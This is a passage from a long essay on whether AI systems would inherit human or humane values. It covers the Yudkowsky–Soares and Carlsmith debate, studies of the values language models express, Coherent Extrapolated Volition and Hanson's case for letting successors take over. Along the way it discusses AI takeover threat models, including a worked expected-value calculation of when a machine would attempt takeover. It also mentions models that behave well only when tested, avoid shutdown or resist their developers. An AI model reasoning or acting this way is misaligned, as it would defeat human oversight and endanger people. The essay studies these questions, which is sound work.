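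Arguments could also change values suddenly. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments meant to undermine moral beliefs by explaining how they evolved. Perhaps we believe that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers only because parents who felt this way had more surviving descendants. If we would hold this belief even if it were false, we may have less reason to trust it. A machine that had learned human values might be persuaded by such an argument and give up the belief.

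Dale and Saad propose using debunking arguments to test methods of giving machines human values. A method that cannot handle these arguments is not a complete solution, and a machine that they mislead is probably vulnerable to other influences too. But a machine whose values no argument could change would be unable to correct our mistakes, some of which may be ones that a debunking argument ought to remove. The test therefore requires a prior view about which revisions would be improvements.

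### How an indifferent process produced beings who care

Yudkowsky accepts that our values have an unflattering history, but he doesn't think this discredits them. In his dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, he asks how an unloving universe could have produced minds capable of love. One speaker keeps offering examples that seem too good for natural selection to explain, and the other explains how natural selection produced each one.

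The explanations of parental love and friendship largely follow his account of sympathy. He adds that mothers can love adopted children too, because they evolved a feeling rather than a calculation about genes, and that being a true friend can be an advantage, because allies try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones. Gandhi's wish to serve even those who did not serve him takes longer to explain. People argue about what their group should do, appealing to shared feelings about fairness, duty and pain. They also tend to prefer simple principles. Together, these habits can lead someone from "don't hurt your friends" to "don't hurt people".

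The questioner still finds it amazing that evolution, which leaves elephants to starve when their teeth run out, could produce anyone who minds. The other speaker replies that we judge the outcome by standards that evolution also produced, so our approval is unsurprising. They agree to call the outcome a moral miracle, meaning that it is wonderful by the standards it produced, though its causes were ordinary. This explanation does not diminish love, just as knowing that flowers evolved to attract bees need not spoil our enjoyment of them.

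In "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", Yudkowsky argues that love had to begin with something that did not love, but that this has to happen only once. In the dialogue's closing passage, children in the distant future ask why they are able to love, and their parents answer that people who also loved created them that way. The ability to love is the gift in the title, and passing it on deliberately is Yudkowsky's picture of inheritance going well.

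In this account, human values evolved under particular conditions, including helpless infants, small groups of hunter-gatherers, allies who could often see through a pretence, and politics conducted by argument. A machine that learned in other circumstances might acquire quite different values, which makes it less reassuring to argue that engineers with good intentions should do at least as well as the blind selection that produced Gandhi. Yudkowsky says that the single criterion of genetic fitness "shattered into a thousand values", and another process could produce values we would not like at all. We also cannot learn much from having succeeded once, because we would see the same record if our success had been luck, as Bostrom argued about evolution generally.

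Engineers have an advantage over natural selection because they can aim at kindness. They may also avoid some of its worst results. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that before fearing a superhuman computer, we should ask whether it evolved by natural selection, which is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish creatures. A machine with a different origin might have no desire to dominate anyone, but by the same reasoning it might have no capacity for love unless people gave it one.

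### The values that language models express

Researchers have begun to measure what language models pick up from human text and feedback. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. They put some 150,000 queries to each model across 625 scenarios. They then scored both people and models on the ten broad values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition, achievement and concern for everyone's welfare.

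The models did not resemble any nation. Most were further from even the most similar country than any two national populations were from each other (at most 0.484 on the paper's measure). About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from differences in average answers, and little from differences in how much the answers varied. The leading companies' models clustered near the edge of the human range. They most resembled a human group that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the people surveyed.

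The answers of 11 of the 21 models examined in detail also varied less than those of any national population. This is not very surprising, because a model answering many times is more like one person than like a country, and one Norwegian who took the survey repeatedly would probably vary less than Norway does. The resemblance between models from different companies is more informative. If such models became the main channel of inheritance, they might pass on only a small part of human values, even if everything they passed on was recognisably human.

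Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to the training that makes models stable and controllable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire the opinions they express. They asked models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, at successive points during training. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

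Most of the change came early, while the models were learning from examples of good answers. Within about the first 9 per cent of this stage, one small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. Its examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. When the researchers instead used Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutrality rose by 1 point and support for immigration rose by 15.

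Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in the WildChat conversations and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the new model learned it from an older model instead of directly from people. A long chain of models trained on one another's answers would have the copying problem described above, and the models' errors would not be independent if they all learned from the same predecessor.

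Developers usually follow this stage with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues report that the standard version rarely changes a model's values much, because both answers in a pair tend to express the same values. The evidence is mixed, since one of the three methods they tested raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. When they built pairs that expressed contrasting values, preference training could change what the models said. Feedback can pass on a value only if the people or programs giving it distinguish answers that express the value from answers that do not.

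These are studies of expressed opinions, which can differ from motives. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) shows how the difference might arise. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9 per cent of the morals that people drew from stories, compared with 2.6 per cent of the morals that models wrote. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 per cent, a much smaller gap in percentage points but in the same direction. Models seem to state familiar values more explicitly than people do, which does not necessarily mean that those values motivate them more.

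A shopkeeper who knows that customers deserve the right change may still keep a banknote that one of them drops. We would learn more about her motives from what she did when nobody was looking, as with the islanders who helped the stranded crew. Similar tests of machines are harder to interpret because a machine that recognises a test can behave well just to pass it.

### The actress and the drunks

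Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods would not give a superhuman machine motives like ours. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main conclusion is that anyone who builds such a machine will by default lose control of it.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from their online supplement, they answer this objection by imagining an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say next. She might become extremely good at it, and she could go on to imitate any of them, but she would not become drunk. Drunkenness would make her worse at predicting them, since she might confuse one drunk with another. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would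 tend to keep her sober.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a language model would predict anger by feeling it, as people often do, because it starts out so unlike us. They think the same is true of kindness. If a company trained a model only on the kindest things people have ever written, its words might move Yudkowsky and Soares to tears, but they think the kindness would still be a performance.

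The example is persuasive partly because being drunk interferes with prediction. Kindness doesn't obviously interfere with it, and a kind actress could predict drunks as accurately as a cruel one. The argument therefore shows that a model need not become like the people it predicts, but not that training would push it away from their better qualities. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a mind could turn out in countless other ways, and that training it to predict doesn't particularly push it towards kindness.

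The actress's motives when she is not performing also matter. If she played a devoted nurse every hour of her life and made every decision as the nurse, it would be hard to say what separate motives she had. Yudkowsky and Soares expect motives to come from training for success at difficult tasks. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* they compare powerful AI with a chess program, whose next move we can best predict by asking what would help it win. That seems right for a program that only tries to win, but it is less clear for one whose training also rewarded it for declining certain ways of winning.

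Others expect minds trained on text to inherit a great deal of human culture. Heylighen thinks that language models learn our values together with our knowledge. A supporter of this view can add that developers create an assistant by selecting one character from the many that a model has learned to portray, all of which come from human writing. Some evidence suggests that models draw on whole characters. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, as though it were portraying the sort of person who would write such code.

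If this is right, machines could inherit much more from human writing than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but they would inherit bad traits along with good ones. Human writing is full of envy, resentment and ambition, and it describes how people behave when others confine them or threaten to change their minds by force. A machine that modelled itself on such a character might resist its developers for recognisably human reasons.

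### How human-like safe motives must be

Carlsmith replied to the book in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, speaking only for himself. He doubts that machines will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Natural selection could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns early what people mean by honesty and harm, so training might attach its motives to those concepts. He acknowledges that a machine can understand a concept without caring about it, and argues only that having the concept early makes caring more likely.

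Carlsmith also criticises pessimists for treating one chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard while drawing no conclusion when many others behave well in unfamiliar situations. He thinks that most of the bad behaviour seen so far has had fairly understandable aims, such as completing a task or avoiding shutdown, and that no AI has yet gone badly wrong in pursuit of a truly strange aim. But he finds it plausible that we would discover alien motives if we understood these systems better.

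Carlsmith mainly argues that machines can be safe even if their motives are strange. A program that sorts photographs may not recognise cats as we do, and someone can fool it with a pattern that would never fool a person, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks such refusals can tolerate more error than a complete vision of a good future can. A machine could refuse to take control in the way an honest woman refuses to lie. She will not tell a lie now, even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later, because she is judging the act itself and not trying to minimise the total number of lies.

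Yudkowsky and Soares think that a machine with many strange desires would probably have at least one that no amount of resources could satisfy, which would give it a reason to take over. Carlsmith answers that a reason may not be enough. Suppose the machine values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at −50 and doing nothing at 0. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, an attempt would be worth 0.9 − 5, or −4.1, so the machine would do better to leave us alone. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, it would be worth 0.99 − 0.5, or 0.49. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 51. A machine that only slightly wants to take over is therefore dangerous mainly when it is almost certain to succeed, and even then a strong objection to taking over could deter it.

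That objection would have to cover a great many acts. If people trained a machine to make money without lying or breaking the law, it might find an equally harmful method that involved neither. The more capable it became, the more such methods it could find. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds smarter than ourselves to refuse power. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is.

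Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether machines must become our successors than about the inheritance of values. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that a powerful enough agent with slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value to us. He thinks a machine with perfect goals would probably take over too, though it would use its power well. He therefore hopes to avoid giving any machine that much power, at least for now, and to use safe assistants to help people decide what to do later. These assistants would not need to care about friendship or novelty, because the people instructing them would. Those people would still have to pass these values on to their children, and if they ever decided to let machines govern without them, it would no longer be enough for the machines to refuse to seize power.

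## The difference between human and humane values

If machines did exactly what people asked, the future would be only as good as what people wanted. Slave traders shipped more than twelve million Africans across the Atlantic to make money, and parents once took their children to watch hangings. Today people raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, most of them on crowded industrial farms, largely because such farms make meat cheap. Most of the farmers and their customers love their families, and few enjoy an animal's pain. A future that fully reflected their values could still have factory farms, even on other planets.

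Some writers who care most about preventing suffering therefore doubt that people should settle space. Settlers would have enormous computing power, and some might use it to simulate minds in torment, out of cruelty or indifference to side effects. They might also stock new planets with wild animals, many of which would live short, painful lives. Compassionate settlers could rescue suffering creatures elsewhere, but these writers think it is easier to create new suffering than to find and stop what already exists.

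Suppose that settlement has a 30 per cent chance of a good outcome, worth +1, and a 70 per cent chance of a bad one, worth −1. Its expected value is −0.4, so preventing it would gain 0.4. Making the settlers humane enough to reverse the odds would gain 0.8. If the bad outcome were worth −10, prevention would gain 6.7 and reversing the odds only 4.4. Prevention is better when the bad outcome is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even people who dread settlement may have reason to work on the settlers' values first, unless they think the worst futures are very bad.

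### What "humane" means

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) defines "human" as "that which we are" and "humane" as "that which, being human, we wish we were". For example, a father who shouts at his children and hates himself for it has a human temper and a humane wish to be patient. An alien might also wish to be better by its own standards, and the result might be admirable, but it would not be humane in this sense because the definition covers only what humans wish they were.

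Under this definition, someone can insist on a human inheritance without admiring human nature as it is. Yudkowsky (2006) writes that evolution carved darkness into our genes, and he thinks creating a mind exactly like a human one is unethical if there are other options.

A precursor of this idea appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky divides a person into three layers. The bottom layer is the mental machinery that nearly everybody shares. The middle layer is the strength of each person's abilities and emotions, which usually follows a bell curve, and the top layer is the person's own beliefs and ideas. He wanted a friendly AI to take its values from the lower two layers, so that its programmers' personal opinions would make no difference.

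He then imagined combining everyone's shared preferences. If a hundred people each want the same cake for themselves, each claim has one supporter. If all hundred also think that nobody should starve, that view has a hundred supporters. Altruistic wishes therefore reinforce one another, while selfish ones do not. He called the result "normative altruism". He also denied that fairness always means splitting the difference. If a boy demands a whole chocolate bar and a girl proposes half each, giving him three quarters would only reward him for asking for more.

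Shared faults reinforce one another as well. If nearly everyone is indifferent to chickens, that indifference will show up as strongly as any altruism, because the method removes what people disagree about, not necessarily what is bad. The 2004 definition improves on this because it depends on whether people would still wish to be indifferent. But it doesn't establish that people wish to be altruistic, so somebody has to find out whether they do. A few months before Yudkowsky's paper, Goertzel (2004) had already written in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that "humaneness" was of primary importance to him, and had linked it to normative altruism.

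### Kindness, opinion and wanting to want

In ordinary English, a humane person is a kind one. Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes compassion, but also self-reliance, moral argument and juvenile mischief. A shy man who wishes he were funnier wishes for something humane in Yudkowsky's sense, even if it wouldn't make him kinder. Yudkowsky doubts that most people have no wish to be better, but he says this is only an intuition and worthless as reasoning.

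Humane values also differ from average opinion. In many societies, most free adults would once have supported slavery. Yudkowsky wants to discover which of our own normal practices will one day horrify us in the same way, and he suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as candidates. If factory farming is another, only a minority may now hold the humane view of it. Evolutionary psychology has a similar limitation. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers it as an alternative basis for defining human values, but a full account of our evolved nature would include revenge as well as affection, and we would need some further standard to choose between them.

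The philosopher Harry Frankfurt came closer in 1971 with his account of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Frankfurt used such cases to explain what makes someone a person and what makes her will free, and he started from the desires people already have. Yudkowsky agrees that we may want things we do not want to want, but he adds that some of our second-order desires would change if we knew more. A boy whose father taught him to despise pity may want to stop feeling it, but he might lose that desire if his mother told him frankly what it was like to be married to a pitiless man.

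### Four hard cases

A man whose daughter was killed by a drunk driver might want the driver to suffer. Some parents in his position wish they could forgive, while others feel that to stop being angry would betray the child. If he mainly wants the driver to understand the harm, he might stop wanting him to suffer but still want him to understand. But if he would still want to be vengeful after learning everything relevant and thinking it over calmly, vengeance is one of his humane values under the definition.

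With jealousy, better information would often be enough, because many jealous people suspect affairs that are not happening. Few people are proud of reading a partner's messages. Yet a wife might not want a husband incapable of jealousy, since she might suspect he wouldn't much mind losing her. Many couples would probably choose a milder and better-informed jealousy over none.

Humane values can include more loyalty to kin than an impartial moralist might like. A mother who pulls her own son out of a river before helping two strangers rarely wishes she were someone who would have saved the larger number first. A mayor who gives his nephew a job may well wish he were fairer. Humane values can therefore include favouring family in a rescue and refusing to favour them for public jobs. Favouring family makes agreement harder, though, because people favour different families.

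The hardest case is a person who wishes to be worse. Suppose a manager keeps an incompetent employee because she feels sorry for him, despises herself for it and wishes she were ruthless. Her wish may rest on a mistake, such as thinking that ruthless people are happier or more admired than they are. It may also conflict with her other wishes, such as to be a good friend. But if she knows all this and still wants to be ruthless, then she, being human, wishes she were ruthless, and the definition cannot rule this out when applied to one person at a time. Because the definition refers to what *we* wish we were, it needs some way to combine her wish with everyone else's.

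### How Coherent Extrapolated Volition works

Yudkowsky's proposal for combining them, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B, since Fred chose A only as a means of getting the diamond. A helper who knew where the diamond was and silently handed him box A would be obeying Fred but not helping him.

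In Yudkowsky's next example, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and says he must because Steve hurts people. His real motive is that he hates Steve, and he has made up the justification. Yet he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a being who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. That conclusion depends on Fred's wish to be a better person, and not just on a fact he is missing, so it already uses the distinction between human and humane values.

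CEV would apply the same reasoning to everyone. A powerful AI would model what people would want if four things were true:

1. They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
2. They thought faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They were more the people they wished they were, as Fred would be without his hatred.
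4. They had grown up farther together, talking to and influencing one another. Yudkowsky does not want to know what each person would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agreed, and leave options open where the future depended on decisions humanity had not yet made. People's wishes would also determine which of their desires counted and how the AI interpreted the results, so those wishes could lead to a different procedure altogether.

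How far the AI should trust its results depends on three quantities. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow for reasons nobody can calculate. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the result to him as he is now. It is short for the truth about the boxes, which he would accept at once, and medium for the verdict about Steve, which would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

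Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if influence were simply numbers multiplied by strength, each member of the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much for their preference to prevail.

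The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because banning one future leaves more options open than requiring one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

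That asymmetry makes sense when the present is tolerable and change is the danger, but it is harder to apply to a wrong already under way. Ending factory farming could be described as a veto on cages or as a command to reorganise the world's food supply, and how much agreement it needed would depend on which description was used. If people's wishes were too chaotic to interpret, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

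### What Yudkowsky later said about it

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the paper that it was out of date two days after he wrote it. He realised that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world. He moved the rules about agreement, including the easy veto, to the description of the pleasant world, and said they might return to the initial procedure only if they did not make that procedure too hard to change. If the procedure required compromise from the start, people might never be able to remove the requirement, because they would have to compromise on how to remove it. He also warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

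Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a distant ideal. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopaedia entry he edited with others (version current in August 2023), he recommends CEV only for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he called it unworkable for a first attempt. CEV is still worth examining because it is his most detailed account of what it would mean for humane values to guide the future, and because its philosophical problems would remain even if the engineering were easy.

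### Whether our better selves have authority over us

Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea as the theory of ideal advisers. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would be hard to digest, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. This advice is uncontroversial because it serves his own wish to feel better.

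The advice becomes more doubtful as the adviser becomes less like the person she advises. In the 1990s David Sobel argued that nobody could be fully informed about every life she might lead, because some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. An adviser who has known many other ways of living cannot experience an Amish life as it feels to a woman who has known nothing else. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have to compare memories formed from incompatible points of view. Sobel added that such an adviser might see ordinary human life as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish her actual self dead. Connie Rosati asked why we should accept the judgment of someone so greatly changed by so much information.

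Railton's formula partly answers this, because it is based on what the adviser would want for the person as she is. A concert pianist who finds simple tunes dull can still choose a good one for a beginner. The formula fails if the adviser thinks she would be better off dead. Adding Yudkowsky's measure of distance helps here, because it gives strange advice less weight. He says he could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a reason he could understand.

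He also denies that CEV "has moral authority" and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Letting such a procedure run the world may seem less odd given that he expects its task to be "emergency first aid", with people left to make their own decisions and invent their own philosophies. A doctor can likewise treat an unconscious patient on a reasonable guess about what she would want, without claiming to be wiser than she is.

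This is a good defence of first aid, but a weaker one of using our better selves to decide what should fill the galaxies, because first aid relies on wishes that the patient would readily recognise. Our present reactions are also an unreliable guide to the distant future. Yudkowsky observes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considers appointing a tolerant "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but a Last Judge from 1800 might well have said no to our world.

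### The order in which people reflect

Suppose Nina believes that she owes more to her family than to strangers, that everyone's interests count equally, and that her principles should be consistent. If she first spends a year thinking about equality, she may decide that family loyalty is a prejudice. If she instead spends that year caring for her dying mother, she may decide that equality is an abstraction with limited uses. Either way, she ends up consistent and glad she changed, so neither outcome looks like a mistake to her.

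Yudkowsky accepts that the order matters. We cannot begin by asking what definition of wisdom we would choose if we were wiser, because that question already requires a definition of wisdom. We can ask what definition we would choose if we knew more and thought faster, then let that slightly wiser self choose the next one. Different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind which we reach as long as it is a good place to live.

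His indifference is reasonable if the endpoints are all good by some standard we already share, but less reasonable if one ends factory farming and another extends it to new planets. It would be safer for an AI to act only on conclusions that Nina would reach in every order, but there might be no such conclusions about her family or about strangers. Yudkowsky would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates, try a second order if the first produces no agreement, and give up if the second also fails. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at an overall design, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and they would be strongly tempted to keep trying until they liked the answer.

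### Whose wishes count

CEV starts from the wishes of every living human. Yudkowsky defends this with a thought experiment in which unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless, but we could tell them to distrust their present opinions, to ask what they would want if they knew more, and to include everyone else's wishes. They would give us the same advice for the same reasons, so he thinks we should follow it ourselves.

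This is persuasive as an argument for fairness between people who might otherwise fight over the AI. But hens cannot build an AI or give advice. Yudkowsky would start with human beings and let them decide whether to give chimpanzees a say. That resembles asking the free citizens of a slave society to vote on whether slaves should be citizens. He could reply that including animals from the start would also be a moral decision, and that programmers have no special right to make it. Both points are fair, and together they show that nobody can decide who gets a say without relying on some moral view.

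Giving each mind a separate say would not avoid the problem. A six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult. Yudkowsky worries that an AI following only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant, even though nearly everyone else would think the baby should grow up. He is unsure whether they are right, and he does not want to settle the matter in advance.

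Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out nice after this reflection. The other 80 per cent might then pass a rule, harmless to the voters themselves, that anyone with computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. This is very close to what the critics of space settlement fear, and Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility". He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the procedure, saying that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The programmers or a Last Judge could switch the AI off before it took effect, but they could not steer it.

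His modesty may go too far. Someone can expect three mistakes in a list of ten without doubting every item equally. A rule against creating minds to torture them is much less likely to be a mistake than a rule about private property, and the programmers would also be responsible for leaving out the rule against torture.

### Whether people would agree

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because they hold different factual beliefs or have reasoned badly, and some act on impulses they would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

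Hatreds cancel only if they oppose each other with similar strength. If 90 per cent of a population despises the other 10 per cent, the hatred accumulates. More knowledge might reduce it, since such hatreds often rest on false beliefs, but showing this would require evidence about the particular hatred.

What people are supposed to agree about also matters. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unfriendly for an AI to exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem. That is surely right, but it is a low standard for agreement. People who all reject extermination may still want to fill the universe with quite different things, and a future that a strong agent optimises for billions of years would have to contain something in particular.

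### An even deeper atheism

Carlsmith uses this difficulty to turn the argument about machines back on human beings. In his terms, an atheist is someone who does not trust a power beyond herself to produce good results. Yudkowsky is an atheist about machines but keeps some trust in human hearts. The "even deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title loses that trust as well, by combining three premises:

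1. When a powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, the result is almost worthless.
2. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after reflection.
3. Some agent will gain enough power to pursue its values without restraint.

If all three are true, each of us should see almost anyone else who gained such power as a kind of paperclip maximiser. We could not even trust ourselves for long, because reading a book or falling in love might change our values a little, and then only our earlier selves would have been fit to rule. Carlsmith does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it.

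The second premise is unwelcome to many people, but it has support. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about everyday matters, such as giving to charity, because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might recommend singing hymns forever inside huge cubes of semiprecious stone. Even people who read the same blogs and argue in the same style can diverge. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might aim at universal bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, might aim at an empty universe.

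Reflection might not bring people's values together. Someone with a false belief about a bridge may discover her mistake when it collapses. Unless there are moral facts that could expose mistaken values in the same way, two people can each remove every inconsistency from their views and end up further apart than they began. Nate Soares has predicted that early AIs will have tangled minds whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve inner conflicts, and Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too.

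### Which premise should give way

The second premise is hard to give up, because nobody has shown that everyone would agree in the end. People have similar bodies, brains and ways of growing up, so they probably agree more with one another than with an arbitrary machine. But loyalty to kin is a reason to doubt that they would agree completely. If Bob wants the best for his children and Sally wants the best for hers, they could understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

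The first premise is the weakest as it stands. Most of us would not expect a future run by a thoughtful stranger of another religion to be as empty as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith also thinks a great many people would create a far better future than that. If he is right, small differences in values do not always ruin a future. Giving a value slightly the wrong weight may do little harm, as with company and knowledge. A disagreement about whether endlessly repeated bliss has any value at all could do much more. The same distinction should apply to machines. A machine's values may be intolerable, but a slight difference from ours is not enough to show that they are.

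People can do the most about the third premise, since Bob and Sally's disagreement becomes dangerous only if one of them gains complete power. Some of their wishes might also be easy to satisfy. If the roughly eight billion people alive shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get 2.5, which should be enough to provide for anyone's children. This would not satisfy someone who wanted as much bliss as the universe could hold. Carlsmith also asks why, if limited wants make people safe, we could not give machines limited wants too.

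Dividing power would let people with different ideals live side by side, but it would not make any of them humane. Someone who owned two and a half galaxies could fill them with factory farms, and the neighbours would have to decide whether their agreement to leave one another alone covered this.

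## Whether a good future could come from non-human values

If humans could fill galaxies with factory farms, beings with non-human values might use those galaxies better. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future not shaped by values reliably inherited from humans would contain almost nothing of worth, which leaves very little room for that possibility. Other writers are more confident that beings with non-human values could create a good future, and a few would welcome machines replacing humanity.

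### A successor's welfare and its conduct

Whether a successor's own life matters is a separate question from whether it would do good things with the future, though the two are easily confused. A pig can suffer, so it matters how we treat pigs, but it does not follow that pigs should govern. A machine that felt nothing might run an excellent hospital, even though switching it off would not wrong it.

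In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano discussed unaligned AI, by which he means AI that is not trying to do what people want. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises him as distinguishing between whether an AI has morally desirable preferences and whether it can suffer in ways that deserve our concern. Christiano fears that compassionate people who argue for kindness to machines will end up also arguing for letting machines do whatever they like. Companies may soon build machines that are better than people at seeming human, and anyone who doubted them would look like a monster. He accepts that people can also be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy, and his answer to both dangers is to find out what the machines are really like.

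*Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argues that a machine that shared our values would look after any conscious machines, including itself, whereas a conscious machine would not necessarily do good, even to other machines. The second claim seems right, but the first is generous to our values, since people who hold them still treat hens badly.

The two concerns can also conflict. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe without mistreating them. For example, confining an AI system and rewriting its desires might make it safer, but we would think it monstrous to do this to a person. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the possibility that the interests of conscious AI systems could outweigh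 our own, in which case we might owe them enormous sacrifices. But having weighty interests would not be a reason to put AI systems in charge, just as it would not be for a billion conscious bigots.

### The case for letting go

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson recalls asking his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted short, stupid robots that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop the same week were happy to have powerful robots, provided the robots had the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed what matters most.

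Hanson asks us to imagine having to leave our country for good. We would look for a country with people we liked, work that paid, cheap goods and protection from thieves. We would not seek out a nation of stupid people or choose one by reading surveys of its values. A retiree would care less about work but just as much about protection from thieves. Hanson says we will all be like that retiree once robots are vastly more capable than people. We will need the robots to obey a law that protects our property, he argues, preferably the same law they use to keep the peace among themselves. Otherwise their tastes will hardly concern us, unless they crowd places we enjoy, such as hiking trails.

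It is also easier to check whether a powerful stranger obeys a rule than whether she shares our values. For example, we can find out whether a paint factory has poisoned a river, even though we can't find out whether its directors care about rivers.

A commenter on the post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that a good law would have to stop anyone from seizing central power. Hanson says we do not much like wild animals, because they ignore our laws and make poor partners. Retired humans might likewise be poor partners for a superintelligence, even if they obeyed every law, and it could then wonder why it had agreed to protect them. Even if the law held, it would only keep us safe, and the robots could still fill the other 20 billion galaxies with paperclips.

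In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that our descendants' values would diverge from ours even without AI. Human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a person retired for thirty years would see as much change as we would expect in 1,500 years. She would live among powerful younger strangers who did not share her values.

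Hanson says the most feared AI scenario, in which a single machine suddenly improves itself and takes over, differs in three ways from one in which our human descendants become strangers to us. The strangers would be machines instead of people born to and raised by human parents. They would arrive faster, which he finds implausible. And one machine would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He questions whether being made of metal can matter so much. Most people who answered him on Twitter worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they assumed the humans would share more of their values, but he says they could hardly explain why. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that grows with our ignorance.

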